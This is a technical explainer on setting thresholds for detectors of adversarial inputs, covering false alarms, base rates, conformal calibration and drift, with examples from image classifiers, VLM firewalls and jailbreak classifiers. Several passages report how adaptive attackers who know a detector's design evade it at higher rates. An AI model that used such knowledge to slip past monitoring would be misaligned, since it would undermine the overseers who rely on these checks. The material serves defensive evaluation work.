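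If the designer has examples of attacks, another option is to choose the threshold that classifies the most inputs correctly in an equal mix of clean and attacked ones. The false-alarm rate then depends on which attacks are in the mix. Suppose ten of 100 clean inputs score between 0.6 and 0.8 and the rest score lower. If all 100 attacks score above 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 classifies every input correctly. If 30 of the attacks score just above 0.6 instead, the best threshold drops to 0.6, which catches those 30 but also flags the ten clean inputs. The false-alarm rate rises from zero to 10% even though the clean inputs haven't changed.

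Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) chose thresholds this way in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. Instead of using a separate verifier, their method runs the primary network again on a simplified, or "squeezed", copy of the image and takes the L1 distance between the two outputs. They squeezed the images with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 block. On MNIST, the detector caught 99.3% of attacks and flagged 1.7% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95.3% of attacks but flagged 20.3% of clean images.

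Xu and colleagues attribute the high false-alarm rate to the classifier, which was only 78.3% accurate and gave unstable predictions for many clean images. The threshold must also have contributed. It was set at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2, so if the network was certain of an image's original label, the image was flagged whenever that label's probability fell below 63% on the filtered copy. Many of the images flagged this way keep the same label after filtering.

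In *Feature Squeezing*, the same three researchers switched to setting the threshold on clean data alone, allowing at most 5% of the clean calibration images to exceed it. They reasoned that real inputs are mostly harmless, so a detector with high accuracy on a balanced mix could still raise too many false alarms to be useful. They still chose the best combination of simplifications by testing each on attacked images, so the detector as a whole depends on the attacks, even though the clean-data threshold keeps its false-alarm rate independent of them.

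### When the system permits fewer alarms than there are mismatches

In the running example, the two networks disagree on 1,400 of 10,000 clean inputs. If the operator permits 500 false alarms, at least 900 of those mismatches must pass, and so will attacked inputs with similar scores. Suppose, as before, that the labels differ on 750 of 1,000 attacked inputs, and that the threshold is high enough to flag only mismatches. The number of detected attacks then depends only on how the scores of those 750 inputs compare with the scores of the clean mismatches.

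| Scores on attacked mismatches | Attacks detected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All above the threshold | 750 |
| Spread in the same way as on clean mismatches | 268 |
| All below the threshold | 0 |

In the middle row, the system flags 500 of the 1,400 clean mismatches, or 36%, and so catches 36% of the 750 attacked ones. The score therefore separates attacks from mistakes no better than a random choice among the mismatches would. Raising the threshold only trades false alarms for missed attacks unless disagreement between the networks is stronger on attacked inputs than on clean ones.

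Label comparison offers no such trade-off. In *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, a paper for a February 2026 security conference, Shen, Bi and colleagues tested MIAED, which flags an input when a small auxiliary network gives it a different label from the primary network. MIAED flagged 7.8% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues note that an operator cannot tune it to a 5% false-alarm rate.

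*Feature Squeezing* shows how much a graded score can help. The primary network for CIFAR-10 was a DenseNet with 94.84% accuracy. The table treats the same network, run on each type of simplified image, as a verifier. Reducing the colour depth leaves fewer possible values for each colour, and non-local means smoothing averages similar patches from different parts of the image. Each threshold was set to meet the 5% limit on the clean calibration images. The detection rate covers successful attacks of 11 kinds.

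| Simplified copy | Accuracy on clean images | Gap, in points | Threshold, out of 2 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit colour | 94.55% | 0.29 | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| 4-bit colour | 93.11% | 1.73 | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 3.66 | 0.7537 | 55.1% |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 89.29% | 5.55 | 1.1296 | 83.6% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | Not reported | Not reported | 1.9431 | 48.6% |
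| 1-bit colour | Not reported | Not reported | 1.9997 | 1.3% |

In the first four rows, detection improves as the gap widens. Comparing labels with the 2 × 2 median filter would flag at least 5.55% of clean images, which is over the limit, but the graded score with the same filter stays within the limit and catches 83.6% of attacks. This is good evidence that a less accurate verifier can work better, though the lost accuracy may not have caused the improvement, because the simplifications also differ in which attacks they undo.

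In the last two rows, harsher simplification changes the network's predictions on clean images so much that the threshold has to rise almost to the maximum. With 1-bit colour, nearly every attack then goes undetected.

The best detector for CIFAR-10 used the highest score from three simplified copies of the image. It caught 84.5% of attacks with 4.9% false alarms, and 61.9% at a threshold that gave only 1.28% false alarms. At the higher false-alarm rate, it caught at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 21% of FGSM attacks. *Feature Squeezing* suggests that FGSM makes larger changes, which the simplification fails to remove. The network then gives the simplified copy the same wrong label as the original, so there is no disagreement to detect at any reasonable threshold.

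Feature squeezing did worse in other researchers' tests. Shen and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks at 5% false alarms, and it caught 5% to 46% of them. MIAED, which compares labels, caught 69% to 82% of the same attacks with 7.8% false alarms. Feature squeezing caught under 6% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with at least 98% in the original paper. Shen and colleagues describe a version that uses operations such as JPEG compression, and their primary network also differed from the original paper's, which may explain part of the conflict. Either way, a graded score based on a poor comparison can detect far fewer attacks than a method that only checks labels but uses a good comparison.

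### Overconfident verifiers

A network is overconfident if its labels are right less often than its probabilities suggest. An overconfident verifier undermines the case for graded scores, because its mistakes on clean inputs look as confident as its disagreements with the primary network on attacks. The 1-bit copies are an extreme example. About one clean image in 20 exceeded the threshold of 1.9997, which means that the network gave its original label a probability below 0.015% on the 1-bit copy.

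The simplest way to recalibrate such a verifier is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the top label. A designer chooses T using clean inputs with known labels, so that, for example, labels given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

Recalibration makes the scores easier to interpret, but it may not improve detection. A quantile threshold flags inputs based only on how the scores rank them. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the ranking by the first score, which is one minus the verifier's probability for the primary network's label. The threshold moves with the scores, so the system flags the same inputs as before.

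With more classes, the ranking can change. Suppose there are ten classes. On one input, the verifier's raw output for one rival label is 5 above its output for the primary network's label, and its outputs for the other eight rivals are 20 below its output for the primary network's label. On a second input, all nine rivals are 2 above. The verifier gives the primary network's label a probability of 0.7% on the first input and 1.5% on the second, so the first looks more suspicious. With a T of 4, these probabilities become 22% and 6%, so the second looks more suspicious.

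A verifier that resists an attack tends to favour one strong rival to the primary's label, the correct one. Clean mistakes can also involve one strong rival, as when the verifier confuses cats with dogs, and recalibration then lowers both kinds of score together. Recalibration would help if disagreement on attacked inputs usually involved several rivals instead. It would be more useful to change which clean inputs the verifier gets wrong with high confidence, for instance by distillation, as in *Learning to Verify*.

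### Keeping the verifier close on clean inputs

Another way to lower the threshold is to derive the verifier from the primary network's training data or structure, so that the two agree closely on clean inputs. In *Less is More*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) train a second network on the same data after removing unusual or ambiguous examples. They argue that such examples help a network generalise but make it more sensitive to attacks. The "sanitised" network should therefore resist attacks somewhat better and make slightly more mistakes on clean images. They measure mismatch as the KL divergence from the original network's output to the sanitised network's output.

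For MNIST, they trained a network on digits in computer fonts and discarded any handwritten digit for which its confidence in the correct label was below 99.99%. This left 30,618 of the 60,000 training images. A threshold of 0.0068 let 98% of clean images pass. If the original network is certain of its label, that threshold flags any image for which the sanitised network's confidence in the same label is below about 99.3%. This is far stricter than comparing labels. Two very accurate networks seldom disagree on clean images, so the designer can also flag slight differences in confidence without exceeding the permitted number of false alarms.

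At that threshold, the detector caught more than 95% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at every strength that Liu and colleagues tried. It also caught 96% of attacks from 15 steps of repeated FGSM, but only 34% from five steps. The sanitised network correctly labelled 99.8% of the weak attacks that the detector missed. Missing them would therefore matter little in a system that outputs the sanitised network's label, but it may matter more in one that outputs the original network's label.

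Liu and colleagues' experiment on SVHN comes close to varying the accuracy gap alone. They removed more and more training images, which lowered the accuracy of the sanitised network, the verifier, from 93.68% to 89.41%, compared with 94.26% for the original network in the same table. Each time, they set the threshold to let 94% of clean images pass. Detection improved until the gap reached about 1.5 points and then fell. They attribute the fall to overfitting on the smaller training set. The text of the paper gives the original network's accuracy as 98.62% instead, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

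Several weak verifiers can also produce a graded score from labels alone. *GGT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses pruned copies of the primary network as verifiers, each retrained after losing about 95% of its connections. The score is the label change rate, the share of copies whose label differs from the primary network's. On CIFAR-10, the primary network was 93.03% accurate and every copy was at least 85.34% accurate, so a single copy could trail it by up to 7.7 points.

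Using many copies helps if they make different mistakes. If each of 30 copies disagreed with the primary network on 12% of clean inputs, independently of the others, at least ten would disagree at once on only about 0.2% of clean inputs. Real copies share some mistakes because certain images are hard for all of them, so the benefit is smaller. Even so, the average label change rate was more than five times as high on adversarial images as on normal ones for CIFAR-10, and more than ten times as high for SVHN.

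To save computation, the system adds copies one at a time and stops when the evidence for either "normal" or "adversarial" is strong enough, with a target error rate of 5% for both false alarms and missed attacks. It used about 30 copies on average and detected 93.6% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. An earlier method, which makes small random changes to the full network, used more copies but detected 74.7% and 44.8%. Its copies stay closer to the primary network and apparently share more of its weaknesses. Among the pruned copies, however, the more accurate designs separated normal from adversarial images better.

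Two choices make these results hard to compare with others. Chen and colleagues count a clean image as adversarial if the primary network misclassifies it, so an alarm on that image counts as a success. They also say the threshold comes from normal images, but their selection step compares normal images with adversarial ones.

A verifier does not have to be a classifier. The verifier in *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019) checks whether the input looks as it should if the primary network's label were correct. Its score for an input y and a label j is the distance from y to the nearest valid example of j. If the primary network calls an altered 3 an "8", the system looks for the most similar genuine 8 and flags the image if the distance between them is abnormally large.

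Searching all possible examples of a label is slow, because people can write an 8 in many ways. Yi and colleagues therefore also propose predicting only some features of the input, such as part of the image, and measuring the error. This verifier doesn't classify inputs, so it has no accuracy gap, but poor predictions cause a similar problem. If the network predicts the features of clean inputs poorly, those inputs get high scores, and the designer must either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

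### When clean inputs differ from the calibration set

A quantile threshold controls false alarms only if future clean inputs resemble the calibration set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* shows how badly it can fail when they don't. The method monitors a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. A sparse autoencoder, a small network inserted into the model, re-expresses the model's internal activity as a few active features from a list of 32,768. The researchers use example attacks to select the 256 features that respond most to attacked images. An image's score is the average number of these features active in each part of the image, and the threshold is the 98% quantile of the scores from 100 clean images.

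On ordinary photographs similar to the calibration set, one version of the detector caught 99 of 100 attacks and flagged two of 100 clean images, which was the target. With the same threshold on medical images, it caught 92 of 100 attacks but flagged about 41 of 100 clean images. The clean medical images activated more of the selected features, so the threshold was much too low for them. Combining features from three layers of the model reduced the false alarms to about 13 per 100 clean images, still more than six times the target.

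The opposite error can also occur. A different attack led to a different set of selected features, and with those features the medical images scored lower than the photographs. The detector then flagged only one clean image but missed 34 of 100 attacks. An operator who monitors only the false-alarm rate would not notice the missed attacks.

Recomputing the quantile on clean medical images would correct the false-alarm rate in both cases. It can't help when clean and attacked inputs have similar scores, as happened when the researchers selected features with one attack and tested them on another. In one such test, the single-layer detector caught only 35% of attacks. With two classifiers, the equivalent danger is a change in conditions that hurts the verifier more than the primary network, such as the artificial fog that robust networks handled poorly.

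### Falcon on commercial services

Shen and colleagues designed Falcon, a detector for classifiers that an operator can reach only through a supplier's interface. Like feature squeezing, it compares the primary network's outputs on two versions of the same image. Falcon compresses and reconstructs the image, then uses what is lost as a noise pattern. A small network chooses how strongly to add this noise back to the image. The noise should mostly avoid the regions that matter for a correct label and disturb the attacker's changes, which tend to lie in the fine detail that compression removes.

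The score adds 1 if the label changes, plus one minus the cosine similarity of the two outputs. This second, graded part is near 0 when the outputs are alike and near 1 when they have little in common. In one test, the label part alone had an AUC of 0.85 against PGD and 0.94 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The graded part alone had AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89, and the two together had 0.99 and 0.96. The graded part was therefore better than the label part against PGD but worse against Carlini-Wagner, and combining them gave more even results than either did alone.

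Shen and colleagues describe a fixed threshold of 0.5 but report most results at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which may require a different threshold for each data set. Every label change scores at least 1, so at a threshold of 0.5 Falcon flags all label changes, and the graded part can only add alarms. The threshold has to be above 1 for any label change to pass.

On six commercial services (Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google), Falcon caught 78% to 96% of each of four kinds of attack at a 5% false-alarm rate. Shen and colleagues summarise this as about 80%, although the 24 results average 87%. A detector that adds ordinary random noise and compares only labels caught 59% to 76%, with false-alarm rates of 11% to 15%. Falcon's advantage is large, but each service's false-alarm rate is based on only 100 clean images, so a measured rate of 5% could plausibly reflect a true rate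 anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

Both detectors' designers also tested them against attackers who knew the method. The low thresholds possible on MNIST seem to help against these attackers, who have to keep the score below the threshold. In *Feature Squeezing*, an attack that other researchers had designed to evade the detector succeeded on 68% of images when the threshold was 0.0029, and on 1% when it could change each pixel by at most 30% of its range. Those researchers had reported 100% success against an earlier version with a threshold of 0.3076, though on a different network.

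Shen and colleagues tested Falcon against an attacker who optimised against both the classifier and an approximation of the detector. The table shows the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. The first column covers four data sets on which Falcon trained with images like those used to train the classifier. The second covers ImageNet when Falcon trained on only ten of its 1,000 classes, which is closer to the situation with a commercial service.

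| Attack that optimises against both | Similar training images | Ten classes only |
|---|---|---|
| DSA (relies on queries to the classifier) | 80% to 88% | 75% |
| PGD | 61% to 69% | 53% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 64% to 71% | 52% |

The paper's text gives a figure of more than 64% for the first setting, but its table includes a result of 60.5%. When the attacker had no knowledge of the detector, the same PGD attack evaded Falcon on only 1% to 8% of images in the first setting and 18% in the second. Far more attacks therefore succeeded when the attacker knew the detector, even though the attacker took only 40 PGD steps and could have taken more.

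## How rare attacks and the cost of errors should set the threshold

Many of the detection rates reported for graded scores assume that an operator can tolerate false alarms on 5% of clean inputs. This limit also affects the choice of verifier. Plain label comparison can still work under a 5% limit when the verifier is a percentage point or two less accurate than the primary network, but under a 0.1% limit, even a gap of 0.2 points rules it out. The right limit depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of error does.

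### Where the 5% figure comes from

The 5% figure is a convention borrowed from statistics. *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with the first formal statement of the 5% criterion, but traces the idea to conventions from around 1900. Fisher often tested agricultural innovations, and *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) explains why a generous limit suited him. If someone wrongly found that an innovation raised yields, others would try to repeat the result, fail, and drop the idea. A false positive therefore did little harm compared with missing a useful innovation.

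The same reasoning suits a detector whose alarms only trigger a quick automatic check. It is much less convincing if each alarm blocks a user or takes up an analyst's time. *Feature Squeezing* adopts a 5% false-alarm rate without deriving it from the frequency of attacks or the consequences of errors. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) ties the tolerable rate to the consequences of acting on an alarm, and warns of "alert fatigue", in which frequent false alarms make people trust the system less.

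*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses a stricter limit because a deployed detector receives far more harmless text than attacks. It tests detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI system will read) and reports the share of attacks they catch when they wrongly flag 1% of harmless text.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The precision of a detector is the share of its alarms that come from attacks. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

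precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

If one input in 10,000 is a successful attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. The table shows how four detectors would handle them. The third is plain label comparison with the verifier from the running example, which had an accuracy gap of 10 points.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected | False alarms | Precision |
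|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 75% | 14% | 75 | 139,986 | 0.05% |
| 90% | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The second detector misses four in five attacks, but its alarms are about eleven times as likely to be real as the first detector's. The first detector can't close that gap by catching more attacks, because catching every one would raise its precision only from 0.18% to 0.20%.

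At this attack frequency, plain label comparison produces too many false alarms even when the accuracy gap is small. A gap of one percentage point produces at least 9,999 false alarms per million inputs, so at most 1% of alarms can be real.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the base-rate fallacy to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 come from an intruder. A detector that caught all 20 of these records would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%,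 but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would reduce it to about 2%. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what such a system can achieve.

Axelsson also suggested, based on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships, that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. He knew of no similar experiments in computer security, so the 50% figure is a rough guide.

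Intrusion detectors have not come close to his target. According to Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, most that use machine learning still have false-alarm rates around 1 in 100, and a rare exception reaches 1 in 1,000.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One, with an AUC of 0.879, raised 12.2 false alarms for every attack it caught when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of "hard negatives", the harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9%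 when all were hard. For a two-network detector, the equivalent of hard negatives would be clean images on which the verifier is confidently wrong.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy in 10% of them. In a follow-up survey, 77% of the responding authors agreed that the fallacy is common in the field. The review recommends reporting precision as well as the detection rate, and drawing ROC curves only up to a false-alarm rate that an operator could handle.

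### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model that looks for attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. It produced far more false alarms than its designers expected, which they attributed to the base rate. They still advise against tightening such a model much further, because they would rather have analysts sift through extra alarms than miss a real attack. Whether that advice is right depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

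Consider all the inputs that receive a particular mismatch score s. Let g₀(s) be how common that score is among clean inputs and g₁(s) how common it is among attacked ones. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging these inputs costs (1 − p) × g₀(s) × F in false alarms. Accepting them costs p × g₁(s) × M in missed attacks. Flagging is cheaper when the second amount is larger, which means when

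g₁(s) / g₀(s) > (1 − p) × F / (p × M).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the score is among attacked inputs than among clean ones. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the right side is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. The system should then flag an input only if its score is at least ten times as common among attacked inputs as among clean ones. If the two errors were equally harmful, the score would have to be 9,999 times as common.

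We can compare the first two detectors in the table in the same way by treating them as two settings of one system. The strict setting, with 0.1% false alarms, stops 20 attacks and raises 1,000 false alarms, or 50 per attack stopped. The lenient setting, with 5% false alarms, stops another 70 attacks but adds about 49,000 false alarms, or 700 for each extra attack.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cheapest choice |
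|---|---|
| Less than 50 times | No detector |
| 50 to 700 times | 0.1% false alarms, 20% detection |
| More than 700 times | 5% false alarms, 90% detection |

If reviewing an alarm costs $2, the lenient setting is worth using only when a missed attack does more than $1,400 of damage. A mislabelled holiday photograph would not cost that much, but a break-in to a company's network easily could, which supports the advice to tolerate more alarms there.

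Under this rule, flagging everything above a single threshold isn't always best. In an earlier example, a verifier gave six of 100 clean inputs a mismatch score of 0.99, while every attack scored about 0.9. The likelihood ratio is high near 0.9 and close to zero at 0.99, so the policy with the lowest expected loss would flag scores near 0.9 and accept the higher ones. Few designers would want to rely on this policy, since the next attack might score 0.99.

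### Choosing a limit without knowing the attack frequency

An operator can estimate g₀ from clean inputs but usually knows neither p nor g₁. Missed attacks seldom leave a record, so the number of detected attacks is a poor guide to the total. Attackers can also become more active at any time, and a new attack method can produce a different distribution of scores. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* sets the threshold on clean data alone, citing the unknown distribution of attacks.

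The Neyman-Pearson approach avoids having to estimate either unknown. The designer sets a limit on the false-alarm rate and seeks the detector that misses the fewest attacks within that limit. If g₁ were known, the best detector would flag the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios. Without it, the designer flags the inputs with the highest mismatch scores, hoping that these scores rank inputs in a similar order. Choosing the limit still amounts to a judgement about costs and attack frequency, even if the designer never states it.

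Another approach is to plan for the worst attack frequency within some range. Yun and colleagues measured their system's accuracy on clean inputs and on inputs attacked using FGSM with a limit of 8/255, at four false-alarm rates. If each error counts equally, overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common attacks are. The last column below is calculated this way.

| False-alarm rate | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs | Best of the four when attacks are |
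|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | Under 14% of inputs |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 14% to 41% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 41% to 76% |
| 15% | 80.34% | 98.64% | Over 76% |

If a false alarm is as harmful as a missed attack, a 5% false-alarm rate is the best choice for this detector only when attacks make up at least a seventh of all inputs. Very few systems face attacks that often. When attacks are rare, a rate below 1% might be better, but 1% is the lowest rate compared.

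If attacks could make up any share of inputs, the worst-case accuracy is the lower of the two accuracies, and it is highest, at 88.53%, with the 5% setting. Yun and colleagues use a more cautious bound, the product of the two accuracies, which selects 10%. When they assume that attacks are at most 1% of inputs, their method selects 1%. The choice of setting therefore depends heavily on the assumed maximum, and an operator who has good reason to believe that attacks are rare but ignores it would get many more false alarms.

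### How many clean inputs a limit requires

The usual quantile procedure guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit only on the calibration inputs, although *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* claims that it "ensures" this. On new inputs the rate may be higher, because the calibration set is a sample and its highest scores may happen to be low.

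In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each and set a threshold on each to allow 5% false alarms. Only about half of the resulting detectors had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

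The sparse-autoencoder detector used 100 clean images and a 2% limit on false alarms. If exactly two of the 100 scores exceed the threshold and no scores are tied, there is about a 68% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 2%.

Conformal prediction corrects the average. For each new input, the system calculates a conformal p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1),

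where n is the size of the calibration set. It flags the input if the p-value is at most the permitted false-alarm rate. Suppose n is 99 and the limit is 5%. The system then flags an input only if at most four calibration scores are as high as its own. If the new input is clean, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the top five with a probability of exactly 5%.

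The threshold calculation works for any score, even a poor one, but it doesn't make the score better at separating attacks from clean inputs. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that the calculation selects a threshold with few false alarms and leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) stresses that this guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a designer might draw. The designer has only one set, and its true false-alarm rate can be above or below the limit. With 99 calibration inputs and a 5% limit, 95% of calibration sets would give a true rate between about 1.7% and 10%. With 999 inputs, the range narrows to 3.7% to 6.4%.

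Tong and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence for the one calibration set the designer has. Their rule sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the limit α is then at most

v(k) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the chance that at least k of the n calibration scores fall below the level that only a share α of clean inputs exceed. The designer picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the permitted risk of breaking the limit. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, only 38 scores may exceed the threshold, compared with 50 under the usual procedure. The higher threshold lets more attacks through. *Score Combining for Contrastive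 OOD Detection* (2025), which concerns inputs unlike the training data, gets the same kind of guarantee by tightening the cut-off for the conformal p-value.

If the calibration set is too small, even its highest score may be too low a threshold. All n scores fall below the correct level with probability (1 − α)^n, so the rule works only if that probability is at most δ. For a 5% limit (α = 0.05) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this requires at least 59 inputs, because 0.95^59 is 4.8% and 0.95^58 is 5.1%. Setting a separate threshold for each class requires that many inputs per class.

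| Limit on false alarms | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence | The same, for each of 10 classes | The same, for each of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 590 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 2,990 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 29,950 | 2,995,000 |

The earlier example with 1,000 classes therefore has too few images per class (50) for class-specific thresholds, even at a 5% limit. The 95% confidence also applies to each class separately. With ten classes, the chance that all ten limits hold could be as low as 60%. To have 95% confidence in all ten at once, a 5% limit would require about 104 inputs per class.

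These minimums are a poor target. With only 59 inputs, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the average false-alarm rate is about 1.7% instead of the permitted 5%. The small sample requires this stricter threshold, so the detector misses some attacks that it would catch with a larger calibration set.

An operator who cares most about precision can also limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows how to control this rate with conformal p-values. The standard method raises an alarm only if an input's p-value is at most the chosen limit times the number of alarms, divided by the number of inputs. With a 10% limit, raising 100 alarms in a million inputs therefore requires p-values of 1 in 100,000 or less. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean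 inputs in the calibration set, so the set must contain at least 99,999 of them.

The same methods can limit missed attacks instead of false alarms if the designer calibrates on positive cases. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for cameras that watch for fires. Past fires are a reasonable guide to future ones, but past attacks are less reliable because an attacker can change methods after the designer sets the threshold.

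### When clean inputs change after calibration

Both guarantees assume that the calibration inputs and later clean inputs are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The assumption fails if the inputs drift, for example when a camera calibrated in summer starts to record fog.

*Feature Squeezing* shows that thresholds can modestly miss their target false-alarm rate even without an obvious change in the inputs. Its thresholds were set for a 5% rate, but on held-out clean images they gave 3.98% for MNIST, 4.93% for CIFAR-10 and 8.33% for ImageNet. Chance alone would seldom produce an excess as large as ImageNet's with about 450 calibration images. Choosing the simplifications that detected the most attacks may also have favoured combinations whose thresholds happened to be too low.

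The rate can vary much more between kinds of clean input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block requests for dangerous information. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26.05% of those in a harder one. If a service calibrated on easy questions became popular with research chemists, its false-alarm rate would rise sharply even without any attacks.

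*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which looks for falsified data from pedestrian-counting sensors, surveys some remedies. Some methods keep adjusting the threshold as data arrive. Other researchers have proved that a weaker form of the conformal guarantee holds under many kinds of dependence between inputs. Axelsson warned, however, that an attacker might gradually teach a self-learning detector to treat hostile activity as normal. An operator who recalibrates on recent inputs therefore needs some assurance that they are clean.

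An operator can use a sequential test to decide when to recalibrate. *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2012) traces the idea of testing exchangeability as data arrive to Vovk and colleagues in 2003. The test uses a martingale, a running total whose expected next value equals its current value. The total is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at fair odds that the next conformal p-value will be low. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy makes money on average.

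Suppose the capital doubles whenever a p-value is 0.25 or less and falls by a third otherwise. With exchangeable inputs, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 1. If drift pushes half of the p-values below 0.25, the capital grows by about 15% per input and typically passes 100 after about 32 inputs.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) uses Doob's inequality to limit false warnings from such a test. If nothing has changed, capital that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. That limit covers the whole stream, however long, whereas a 5% limit on each input keeps producing false alarms. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024), a martingale for an image classifier stayed below 1 on ordinary images and reached as much as 10^200 on corrupted ones.

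Each of the gambler's p-values must compare an input with all the earlier ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes that p-values sharing one fixed calibration set depend on one another, which would make the odds unfair. The bets should also cover unusually high p-values, because drift can lower mismatch scores and hide attacks.

A warning shows that the stream has changed but not why. Either fog or a large wave of attacks could trigger it. A few attacks in a million inputs would barely affect the total. *USAD* met a similar limit when testing whole batches for adversarial inputs. When attacks made up 10% of a batch, the chance of detecting them rose from 65% to 96% as the batch grew from 50 to 1,000 inputs. At 1% to 2%, every method tested had limited power. Sequential tests are therefore better suited to checking whether the threshold is still valid than to finding rare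 attacks.

### Adding a second check

The calculation changes if an alarm triggers a second automatic check. In the first example, the detector flagged 90 attacks and 49,995 clean inputs in a million. Suppose a slower, more accurate check confirms 90% of those attacks and only 2% of those clean inputs. The system then raises 81 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, a precision of 7.5%. The strict threshold also gave 1,000 false alarms but caught only 20 attacks. The second check runs on just 5% of inputs, so it can use much more compute per input than the first. At one minute per alarm, a person would need 835 hours to review the first detector's alarms and 18 hours to review those left after the second check.

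A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a first stage of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives figures from a deployed system that looks for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot past its safety rules) in requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little compute screens every conversation using the chatbot's internal activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

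In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. In a million queries, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down from 0.38% for the original system. That figure counts all flagged queries, including any that were harmful, so the true false-alarm rate may be slightly lower.

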